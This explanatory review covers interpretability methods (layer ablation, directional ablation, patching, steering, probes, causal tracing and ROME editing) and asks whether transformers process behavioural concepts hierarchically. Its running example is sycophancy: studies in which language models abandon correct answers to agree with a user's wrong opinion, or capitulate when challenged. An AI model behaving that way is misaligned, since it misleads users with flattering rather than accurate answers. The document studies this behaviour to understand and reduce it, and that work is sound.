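# Does layer-wise ablation show that transformers process behavioural concepts hierarchically?

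## Transformer layers, behavioural concepts and ablation

Researchers use layer-wise ablation to study how a language model works. They disable or alter part of the model's computation at one depth, measure how the output changes, and repeat this at other depths. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers before predicting the next word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 has 80. Suppose an edit at layer 12 changes the model's behaviour in one way and an edit at layer 20 changes it in another. One possible explanation is that the two layers perform different stages of the behaviour.

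Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, relies on this inference. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly on its own but wrongly once the user named a wrong option. They then overwrote the model's internal state, one layer at a time, with its state from the run without the opinion. This began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. In a comparison run with no opinion, where the correct answer had moved to a different letter, overwriting did almost nothing before layer 17. They conclude that the model registers the opinion first and retrieves an answer several layers later, and that the opinion biases the retrieval.

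*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already described a "two-stage emergence" of sycophancy in the same Llama model, using questions from the same benchmark. In the first stage, at around layer 19, the answer the model favours shifts. In the second, its internal state diverges more broadly in deeper layers. Both papers find two stages, but the stages differ. Both also infer from differences between layers that the layers perform different functions. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the edits do to the computation and on what else could produce the same differences.

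### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the update as

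x_(l+1) = x_l + c_l, where c_l = Attn_l(x_l) + MLP_l(x_l + Attn_l(x_l)).

Here x_l is the stream entering layer l, and c_l is that layer's contribution. After n layers, the stream is x_n = x_0 + c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(n−1). A fixed "unembedding" matrix then turns this final stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model's prediction follows from these.

"Ablating layer 20" can mean deleting c_20, which removes what that layer added, or editing the stream at layer 20, which alters the running total of everything since the input. A large effect from editing the stream therefore does not show that layer 20 wrote the relevant information. Both interventions also change later contributions, because each depends on the stream it receives. Some later components change in ways that offset part of the ablation's effect (self-repair).

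### Concept directions and their removal

A behavioural concept is a property of how a model acts or responds, such as sycophancy, emotional tone or truthfulness, not a fact or a grammatical feature. Such a concept rarely corresponds to a particular next word, so researchers have to decide what counts as an instance. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count a response as sycophantic agreement if it repeats a user's false claim on a question that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. For example, the model might repeat a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 despite giving the right answer when prompted neutrally. They treat flattery as a separate behaviour.

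Given examples with and without the behaviour, one can look for a concept direction, a direction in the residual stream whose activation tracks the concept. The usual method is a difference of means. Record the activation h (the stream vector at a chosen layer and token) for every example, average it within each group, and subtract:

w = mean of h over examples with the behaviour − mean of h over examples without it.

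Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector v. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the sycophantic examples averaged (4, 5) and the others (1, 1). Then w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8).

What v measures depends heavily on the examples. If a model mostly gives in on hard questions, the difference of means may separate hard questions from easy ones. To avoid this, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question. The fitting method can matter less. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that the difference of means and a trained classifier gave nearly the same sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

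Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

In the example, the component of h = (5, 5) along v is h·v = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7v = (4.2, 5.6) leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The same operation moves both group averages, (4, 5) and (1, 1), to the same point, (0.16, −0.12). It removes the average difference between the groups without changing anything at right angles to v.

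### One layer, a band of layers, or all of them

Whole-layer ablation is much cruder because it removes everything a layer does, including grammar and factual recall. It sets c_l to zero, so x_(l+1) = x_l and the next layer receives the same input that layer l did. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes skipping several consecutive layers in this way without retraining, so a later layer receives a kind of input it did not receive in training. A drop in sycophancy after skipping layers may therefore just mean that the model has become worse overall.

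Directional ablation at one layer is narrower, but it has a different weakness. Right after the edit at layer l, the stream has no component along v. By the update equation, its component along v at a later layer m is the sum of what layers l to m − 1 write in that direction. The concept can therefore return if one of these layers computes it again from other information in the stream.

For this reason, Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removed a direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The behaviour studied was asking a clarifying question instead of answering, on requests that conflict mildly with commonly trained values. Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction on one half of the data and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. Ablation cut the behaviour from 21 of 50 items to 9 in the first test, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the second. Removing a random direction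 as a control changed the wording of most responses but left the counts nearly unchanged, at 19 and 23. Aamir and Bin Adil also ablated a direction at every layer, for capitulation (giving up a correct answer when the user objects). In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of switching to a wrong answer fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). That is about a quarter of the behaviour, so most of it did not depend on the direction they removed.

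Ablating a direction at all layers at once gives a single number, which can show that a behaviour depends on the direction but not at which layers. It therefore cannot by itself support a claim about stages of processing.

Ablation over a band of consecutive layers falls between these extremes, and its effect also depends on how many directions are removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested this in Ouro, a model that sends its activations through the same block of layers several times. Removing one concept direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers intact, while removing ten left 6 intact. The paper's explanation is that the next pass can reconstruct what is lost when few directions are removed, but not when many are. A null result from removing few directions is therefore weak evidence that the ablated layers carry nothing relevant.

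### What takes the place of the removed activation

An ablation must replace the value it removes with another. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over a reference set of inputs, while resample ablation inserts its value on some other input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), these two methods delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant, such as generic grammar processing. They are not interchangeable. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many insertions.

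Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these on one scale. They take two matched inputs from opposite classes and measure the activation along some direction on each. A dose of λ = +1 keeps the original value, λ = −1 swaps in the value from the opposite class, and λ = 0 sets it to the midpoint. In the two-dimensional example, the sycophantic average has a component of 6.4 along v and the non-sycophantic average has 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9 and each class sits 2.5 away from it. Setting the component of the sycophantic average to zero is a dose of (0 − 3.9)/2.5 = −1.56, which removes the sycophancy signal but also pushes the activation well past the ordinary non-sycophantic value. Since class averages differ from layer to layer, the same edit formula can give a different dose at each depth.

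### Patching, steering, probes and the logit lens

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. In the experiment described above, Chen and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last token. They measured the gap between the logits of the original answer and the changed answer, rescaled so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. Both prompts end with the same token, so a patch before the first layer changes nothing and scores 0, while a patch after the last layer reproduces the original output and scores 1. The score therefore has to rise somewhere in between, and only the location and shape of the rise are informative.

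Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the stream, so that h becomes h + αv. When Jalal-Kamali steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 40, the rate of clarifying questions rose from 0% at α = −12 to 86% at α = +12, compared with 40% without steering. The median length of the stream vector at that layer was 12.1, so the strongest steering added a vector about as large as the activation itself. Steering can show that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, though perhaps only under conditions that ordinary text never creates. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour.

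A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts a label from activations. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), separate probes predict sycophantic behaviour from each layer and each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. High accuracy means that the information is present, but the model may not use it, and it may not be about the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali's probe predicted from the 70B model's activations whether it would ask a clarifying question, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 where chance is 0.5. But a probe on a 1B model that had written none of the responses reached 0.72, because ambiguous prompts tend to lead to clarifying questions and any competent model represents the ambiguity.

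The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

p_l = softmax(W · norm(h_l)), where W is the unembedding matrix.

The method ranks possible next tokens at every layer, and Wang and colleagues used these rankings to identify a turning point at layer 19. It misses information that does not yet take the form of an output token, so Chen and colleagues used patching to find the earlier trace of the opinion. The ranking method is also poorly suited to concepts such as credibility and refusal, which have no single word to look for.

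### The layer profile

A layer profile plots an intervention's effect against the layer where it is made. The effect at layer l is the outcome measure with the edit at l minus the same measure with no edit. Profiles vary in shape. When Tigges and colleagues patched a sentiment direction fitted on toy sentences, the effect on real film reviews tended to be strongest near the middle of the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement and saw effects emerge at around layer 20. Henry (2026) reports in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that the effect of ablation depends on the layer in some models but is the same at every layer in others, which Henry attributes to redundant encoding of the concept.

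Researchers often fit a new direction v at each layer, in which case two points on the curve differ both in where the edit happened and in what it removed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) acknowledges this about one of its own layer comparisons, which uses the direction available at each layer.

The outcome measure matters at least as much. Henry and *Geometric Evolution Maps* measure how far apart the two groups of activations remain after the edit, which is a fact about the model's internal geometry; Henry says explicitly that the ablation results have no validation for behavioural steering. Studies of behaviour mostly use one of the following:

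- Answer logits, usually the difference between two candidate answers. This is precise, but it requires a question with a short fixed answer.
- The rate of a behaviour. Wang and colleagues count the share of questions on which the model picks the user's wrong option, which averaged 63.7% across seven models when the user stated an opinion.
- Graded text, where a classifier or another language model labels free responses.

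Behaviours such as flattery can only be measured by grading, which is noisy. Aamir and Bin Adil's grader, a Claude model, agreed with a human annotator on 81% of 200 sampled exchanges. They also found that running the same model at lower numerical precision changed roughly one label in ten, which is a serious problem when the effect of interest is under five points. Rates also change only when the model's answer switches, so logits can climb gradually over ten layers while the rate, computed from the same runs, jumps at one of them.

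## What it means for a concept to be localised to layers

The statement "sycophancy is in layer 15" can mean at least six different things, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Claim about layer 15 | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode the concept there | Train a classifier on the layer's activations |
| The model first computes it there | Find the first layer where the concept appears, block that layer's contribution, and check whether it still appears |
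| Later components read it there | Change the concept at that layer while holding chosen later components fixed |
| Removing it there changes behaviour | Ablate the concept at that layer |
| Adding it there produces the behaviour | Steer at that layer, or patch in an activation from another run |
| The weights that store it are there | Edit that layer's weights and test what the model has lost or learned |

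One of these claims can be true of a layer while another is false. Many of the clearest examples come from grammar and factual knowledge, where correct answers are easy to define.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

A probe shows that information is present in a model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the model also uses it. They studied BERT, an early 12-layer transformer from Google that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each of six linguistic properties, they trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final activations, then removed the directions that the classifier relied on. They repeated this with a new classifier trained on what was left, until a classifier could do little better than guess the most common label. This amounts to repeated directional ablation, which is needed because a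 property such as part of speech occupies far more than one direction. Finally, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
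| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer fairly well, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Removing the 12 part-of-speech labels lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Removing syntactic dependency lowered it even more, but removing the same number of dimensions at random (738 of BERT's 768) did almost as much damage, so the drop is weak evidence that BERT uses syntax. Probe accuracy did not correlate with how much accuracy fell after removal, though six properties are too few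 to establish whether the two are related.

### Erasing a property and looking for it later

Phrase boundaries might still have mattered earlier in the model and remained in the stream. Elazar and colleagues therefore erased properties at one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run, and trained new probes on each of those layers. When BERT's input included the word in question, later layers largely recovered its part of speech. Later probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal after erasure at any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below after erasure in the second half of the model.

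The pattern reversed when the word was masked, as in BERT's pretraining. Erasing part of speech at layer 2 left probes of later layers at 33% to 42% accuracy, barely above guessing. Whether later layers can restore a property therefore depends on the input as well as the layer. Even when a property recovers, later layers may not have recomputed it, because it may have survived in a nonlinear form that linear classifiers could not find and remove.

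In the same experiment, the layer where a property was easiest to decode was not always the layer where removing it did the most harm. When the word was hidden, removing part of speech hurt word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode it accurately only towards the end of the model. When the word was visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but removal did the most harm at layer 11, where the prediction score fell by 41 points. Removing information about where phrases end did the most harm at layer 6 when the word was hidden. This fits the idea that BERT uses phrase boundaries in its middle layers and carries them to the last layer without using them again.

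Identifying where a model first computes something is harder still, because the result depends on the probe. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gave Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," and looked for the next item at each layer. A small trained network, placed between the layer and the unembedding, recovered the right token for more than half of the prompts as early as layer 1. The logit lens, which needs no training, did not reach 10% until layer 19. Billa takes the gap as a sign that the answer is present early in a nonlinear form. But the trained network may itself have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday, in which case layer 1 would only need to contain the word "Wednesday". To show that a layer computes the answer, researchers would also have to block that layer's contribution and see the answer disappear.

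### Tracing a fact through the layers

Much of the debate about localisation began with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that involves three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle" makes the model likely to answer wrongly.
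3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but one internal state at one token and layer takes its value from the clean run.

The effect of a state is the amount of probability that it restores:

effect = P(correct answer, corrupted run with one state restored) − P(correct answer, corrupted run).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

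In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues tested which components use the restored state. They restored the clean state at one layer but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. In this case, restoring an early state brings back the right answer because MLPs in the middle layers use it and add to the residual stream, even though the early layer does not store the fact.

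From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts about a subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any given fact equally well. To test the proposal, they changed the weights of a single layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats one MLP weight matrix W as a lookup table. It takes a key k that represents the subject, finds a value v that makes the model give the new answer, and changes W slightly so that Wk = v. On a set of 10,000 factual statements, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well, at 99.6%, but Meng and colleagues claim that ROME's edits have the advantage of carrying over to rephrased statements while leaving other facts alone.

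### Storing a fact and overriding it

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit at that layer should work better than an edit elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. They edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result as

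rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit worked completely.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

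These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at that one layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the strongest links appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure, and even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

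In their explanation, tracing shows where information about a fact travels in a normal run, while editing shows where a change can outweigh that information. Since many layers add to the same residual stream, a strong enough edit at one of them can override what the others contribute. Their hypothesis is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, the result does not refute tracing, but a successful edit no longer confirms it. They also point out that rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which is a difficulty for the hypothesis because it suggests that where information enters the stream should matter.

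Later work has mostly supported the separation. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing every fact at one fixed layer with editing each fact at its own best layer, across three models and five datasets. The fixed layer usually worked almost as well. On the hardest dataset for GPT-2 XL, edits succeeded 82.6% of the time at the best fixed layer, 89.0% at each fact's own best layer, and 68.9% when causal tracing chose the layer. Datta and colleagues used the test data to pick the layers for the first two figures, which favours those figures, but they found that layers picked using a separate dataset were usually just as good.

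Tracing does predict where editing works in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two in LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well at layers with little tracing effect. Tracing, a gradient-based method and knocking out MLPs agreed with one another in both models, so the mismatch in Dream came from a difference between where the model recalls a fact and where an edit can change it, rather than from a fault in one localisation method.

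Even the location that tracing gives for a single fact can be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger*'s (2026) examples, the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris peaks at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording. Training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) reports a shift from layer 8 to layer 14 in a Qwen3 model after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and verbal descriptions of general rules to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, but instances of the same rules to layers 13 to 15. A tracing peak is therefore specific to a model and a kind of prompt, and may not be a property of the knowledge itself.

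### Changing truthfulness from unrelated locations

The same problem arises for a behavioural concept. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to separate true from false answers to questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, then selected the 16 heads with the best probes. Steering at those heads with difference-of-means vectors made the model's answers more truthful, while steering at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. On this evidence, truthfulness appears to be localised.

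The comparison was unfair, however, because the same activations supplied both the probe scores and the steering vectors. A head with a poor probe might also get a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find at each set of heads. Edits at random heads were often as effective as those at the selected heads, and nearly as good as edits trained on all the heads together. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five worked about as well, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

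So an intervention can make a model answer truthfully even when it is applied where a probe finds little information about truth. This is strong evidence against inferring a concept's location from a successful edit. It is weaker evidence that truthfulness has no location, because a trained edit can create a signal that later layers respond to even if the model doesn't normally produce it there. The experiment also didn't remove anything, so the model might still depend on the selected heads in ordinary use.

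### Which layers respond to steering

If steering succeeded at the same depth for every concept, its best layer might reflect a general stage of processing. In practice the best layer varies a great deal. Billa tried to predict it for 24 concepts in five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-8B. Each concept had two possible answers, and every answer was a single token. The predictor was the logit lens:

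A(l) = share of prompts for which the correct token ranks first when the unembedding is applied at layer l.

Billa then steered prompts towards a target answer with a difference-of-means direction and measured how much that answer's probability rose. Concepts with a higher peak in A responded more strongly to steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama-8B, steering towards a target continent raised its probability by 77 percentage points. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, where A stayed below 5% at every layer, steering typically changed the target answer's probability by less than one percentage point.

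Concepts could be decoded at layers where steering had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier scored above 93% at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, also failed for facts. Steering towards "Paris" at layer 13 had no effect, but at layer 22 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering refusal at the middle layer did work, however, in the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

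According to Billa, steering works when the added direction, passed through the unembedding, favours the target token. This makes sense for facts, but it limits what the result can show about processing, because adding such a direction late in the model is close to writing the answer straight into the output. The method also tests only single-token answers, which rules out behaviours such as sycophancy. Part of the correlation is trivial, because concepts the lens cannot detect at all rarely respond to steering. Excluding them lowers the correlation to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, although it stays above 0.8 in the other three models. The predictor can also be badly wrong. For geography in Gemma-2-2B, it selected layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

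Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found even more variation across up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested two ways of making a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms or translating words, without showing it any examples. The first takes a task vector, which is the stream vector from a prompt with five worked examples, and copies it into a prompt with none. The second adds a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, to the stream. For both, they tried every layer and kept the best.

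Task vectors reached 90% of five-shot accuracy in only 35% of the model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 52%, but only after a search over the number of heads and the vector's strength as well as the layer. The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including their depth, number of heads and type of attention, but found no pattern that explained the differences. The best layer in one model is therefore a poor guide to the best layer in another, even for the same task.

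### Concepts that form over a stretch of layers

All of these experiments look for a best layer. Henry proposes instead that a concept forms over a stretch of depth, called a Concept Allocation Zone. To find the zones, Henry measures how far apart two groups of examples are at each layer, relative to the spread within each group:

S(l) = ‖mean_A − mean_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B)).

Here mean_A and mean_B are the average activations of the two groups at layer l, and tr Σ is the total variance within a group. A zone is the range of layers between one low point of this curve and the next, with a peak in between. Across 35 models and seven concepts, including credibility, sentiment and negation, each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model. Where a concept had two peaks, its directions at those peaks were only loosely similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.12 to 0.41. A direction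 fitted at one depth may therefore miss much of what separates the same examples at another.

This is a useful warning against reading too much into one peak, but the zones do not show where a model does the computation. They cover every layer by construction, and in GPT-2 XL a single zone for the concept of causation spans all 48 layers. Henry states that a zone's score measures how clearly the groups separate, not the zone's causal importance. The ablation tests are also partly circular, because they measure the same difference that the ablation shrinks. In a small behavioural test, ablating at the peaks had no more effect than ablating at matched control layers.

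None of the seven predictions that Henry published in advance has held up in the preprint. Henry predicted, for example, that ablation would work best in the middle of a zone. But in older model families such as GPT-2 and Pythia, where the direction persists in the residual stream, ablation worked best near the end, where it did the least damage to other abilities.

In the preprint's second version, from August 2026, Henry also withdraws several claims made in the first version in May. The first version reported that concepts appear in a similar order across models, with a positive correlation in all 26 models tested. In the new analysis, the median correlation is 0.05, and only 17 of 29 models have a positive correlation. Henry also withdraws the claim that a concept switches abruptly from one encoding to another between peaks, and no longer claims support for the prediction that zones at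 similar depths match across models. After Henry rebuilt the dataset, the peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL, the main worked example, moved from layer 29 to layer 45.

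## Hierarchical processing and its rivals, tested by removing whole layers

Even a reliable way of placing a concept at particular layers would not show that a model processes it hierarchically. Hierarchy concerns how the computations at different depths fit together. Suppose a model registers that a user holds an opinion and then uses this to decide whether to agree. For that to count as hierarchical processing, three conditions have to hold:

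- Order: on a given prompt, the model registers the opinion at an earlier layer than the one where it settles on agreeing.
- Dependence: the later layers work out the response from the registered opinion, so changing what the model registered changes what it decides.
- Content: the two results differ in kind. Here one describes the prompt and the other describes the response.

Every transformer layer reads a stream that contains whatever the earlier layers wrote, so it always depends on them in some way. Processing is hierarchical only if the later computation uses the particular earlier result in question.

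Researchers often cite a gradient of abstraction as evidence for hierarchy, but it meets only the content condition. Probes find simple properties such as part of speech in early layers, and more abstract ones, such as what a pronoun refers to, in later layers. A model could work out part of speech by layer 5 and pronoun reference by layer 15, each directly from the words, with pronoun reference coming later because it takes more steps. The two would still form a gradient, but erasing part of speech would leave pronoun reference intact. The gradient doesn't establish order either, because it averages over many inputs, and a property that comes earlier on average can still come later in many individual sentences.

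### Parallel paths and iterative refinement

Two rival accounts come from research on image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained networks without retraining them. VGG, an older design, passes its input through each layer in turn, and removing any one of its 15 layers reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, as a transformer layer does. Removing a single block from a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, except that removing a block that reduces the image's resolution did modest damage.

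Veit and colleagues explain this by writing out the running total. With two blocks f_1 and f_2 and input y_0, the output is

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)).

Information can pass through each block or bypass it, so a network of n blocks has 2^n paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from VGG removes its only path. On this account, the network resembles an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged, and loses accuracy gradually as it loses members. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten blocks at random, about one path in a thousand remained, but the error rate was still only around 20%. Shuffling blocks also raised the error gradually. The paths that matter seem to be short, since most of the training signal came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, while the average path crosses about 55.

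A weakness of the account is that the paths are not really separate. Because f_2 is nonlinear, its output does not split into one part that came through f_1 and another that bypassed it. Also, even a path of 10 layers is long enough for a hierarchy with several stages.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, raise another problem: the ensemble account leaves open how a layer can still work when its input changes. They propose that a group of successive layers all estimate the same features. The first layer in the group makes a rough estimate and the rest improve it, so removing one makes the next layer's input noisier but does not change what kind of input it is. They formalise this as

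E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0,

where a_i^k is the value of feature i after layer k, A_i is the value towards which that feature converges, and E is the average over inputs. If this holds at every layer, the average change from one layer to the next is zero. A layer may raise the estimate for one image and lower it for another, but it does not turn the feature into something else.

Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network, which has four groups of blocks. The average error was close to zero in the first three groups, and its spread shrank from block to block within each group. The fourth group underestimated the final values. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because A_i is defined as the feature's final value, and even a random walk gets closer to its endpoint.

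A network can refine its representations iteratively and still be hierarchical. Greff and colleagues expect refinement within each group of layers and a jump in abstraction between groups, where the dimensions of the activations change. They also note that the traditional view of deep networks does not strictly require a new level of abstraction at every layer. A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so the architecture does not mark where one stage would end and the next begin.

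### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about deleting layers, reordering them, and restoring a later layer. Greff et al. and Veit et al. discuss deletion and reordering. The predictions for restoring a later layer follow from the definitions above.

| Account | Delete one layer | Swap two neighbouring layers | Delete an early layer, then restore a later layer's contribution to its normal value |
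|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy with a new level at every layer | Performance collapses | Performance collapses | Large recovery if the restored layer is the next level |
| Hierarchy of stages, each several layers long | Mild damage within a stage, severe if a stage depends on that one layer | Mild within a stage, severe across a boundary | Large recovery if the restored layer produces the later stage's result |
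| Iterative refinement | Mild damage | Mild damage | Small recovery, similar for many later layers |
| Parallel shallow paths | Mild damage, growing smoothly as more layers go | Mild damage | Little recovery, because the later layer barely depended on the deleted one |

In the last column, the experimenter must restore only the later layer's contribution c_l. Restoring the whole stream at every token would bring back the normal output under any of these accounts, because all later computation depends only on the stream.

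Severe damage at every layer would favour a strict hierarchy. Mild damage counts against one, but the other three accounts all allow it, and it can also occur because later components compensate for the deletion. Deletion and swapping are therefore poor tests of whether a model works in stages, although much of the evidence comes from them.

### The claim that BERT repeats the classical pipeline

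The best-known claim of hierarchy in a transformer comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), and it was not based on ablation. Older language software worked in a fixed sequence: it tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and then linked expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). The paper reported that BERT represents these steps in the same order.

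They trained probes for eight labelling tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT. Each probe saw only the vectors for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. They used two measures of depth. For one, a probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights, and the average layer under those weights gave the task's centre of gravity. For the other, they trained a series of probes that could each see one more layer than the last:

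gain at layer l = score with layers 0 to l − score with layers 0 to l − 1.

The average layer, weighted by these gains, is roughly where the model first gets an example right. If a task's score rises by 6 points at layer 2 and by 2 points at layer 10, the average layer is (2 × 6 + 10 × 2)/8 = 4.

Both measures put part of speech first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. A 12-layer BERT gave the same general order, at roughly the same relative depths. But for many tasks the two measures pointed to different layers, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early gains come from easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow cues. Semantic tasks were hard to assign to particular layers, and for two of them the weights were close to uniform.

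Some individual sentences did not follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes at early layers labelled Toronto as a city. After the probes could identify Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. A later step in the classical pipeline seems to have corrected an earlier one. That would be dependence in the opposite direction to the pipeline, but the probes show only that one label changed after another became readable. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that finding a pattern with a probe does not reveal how the model uses it.

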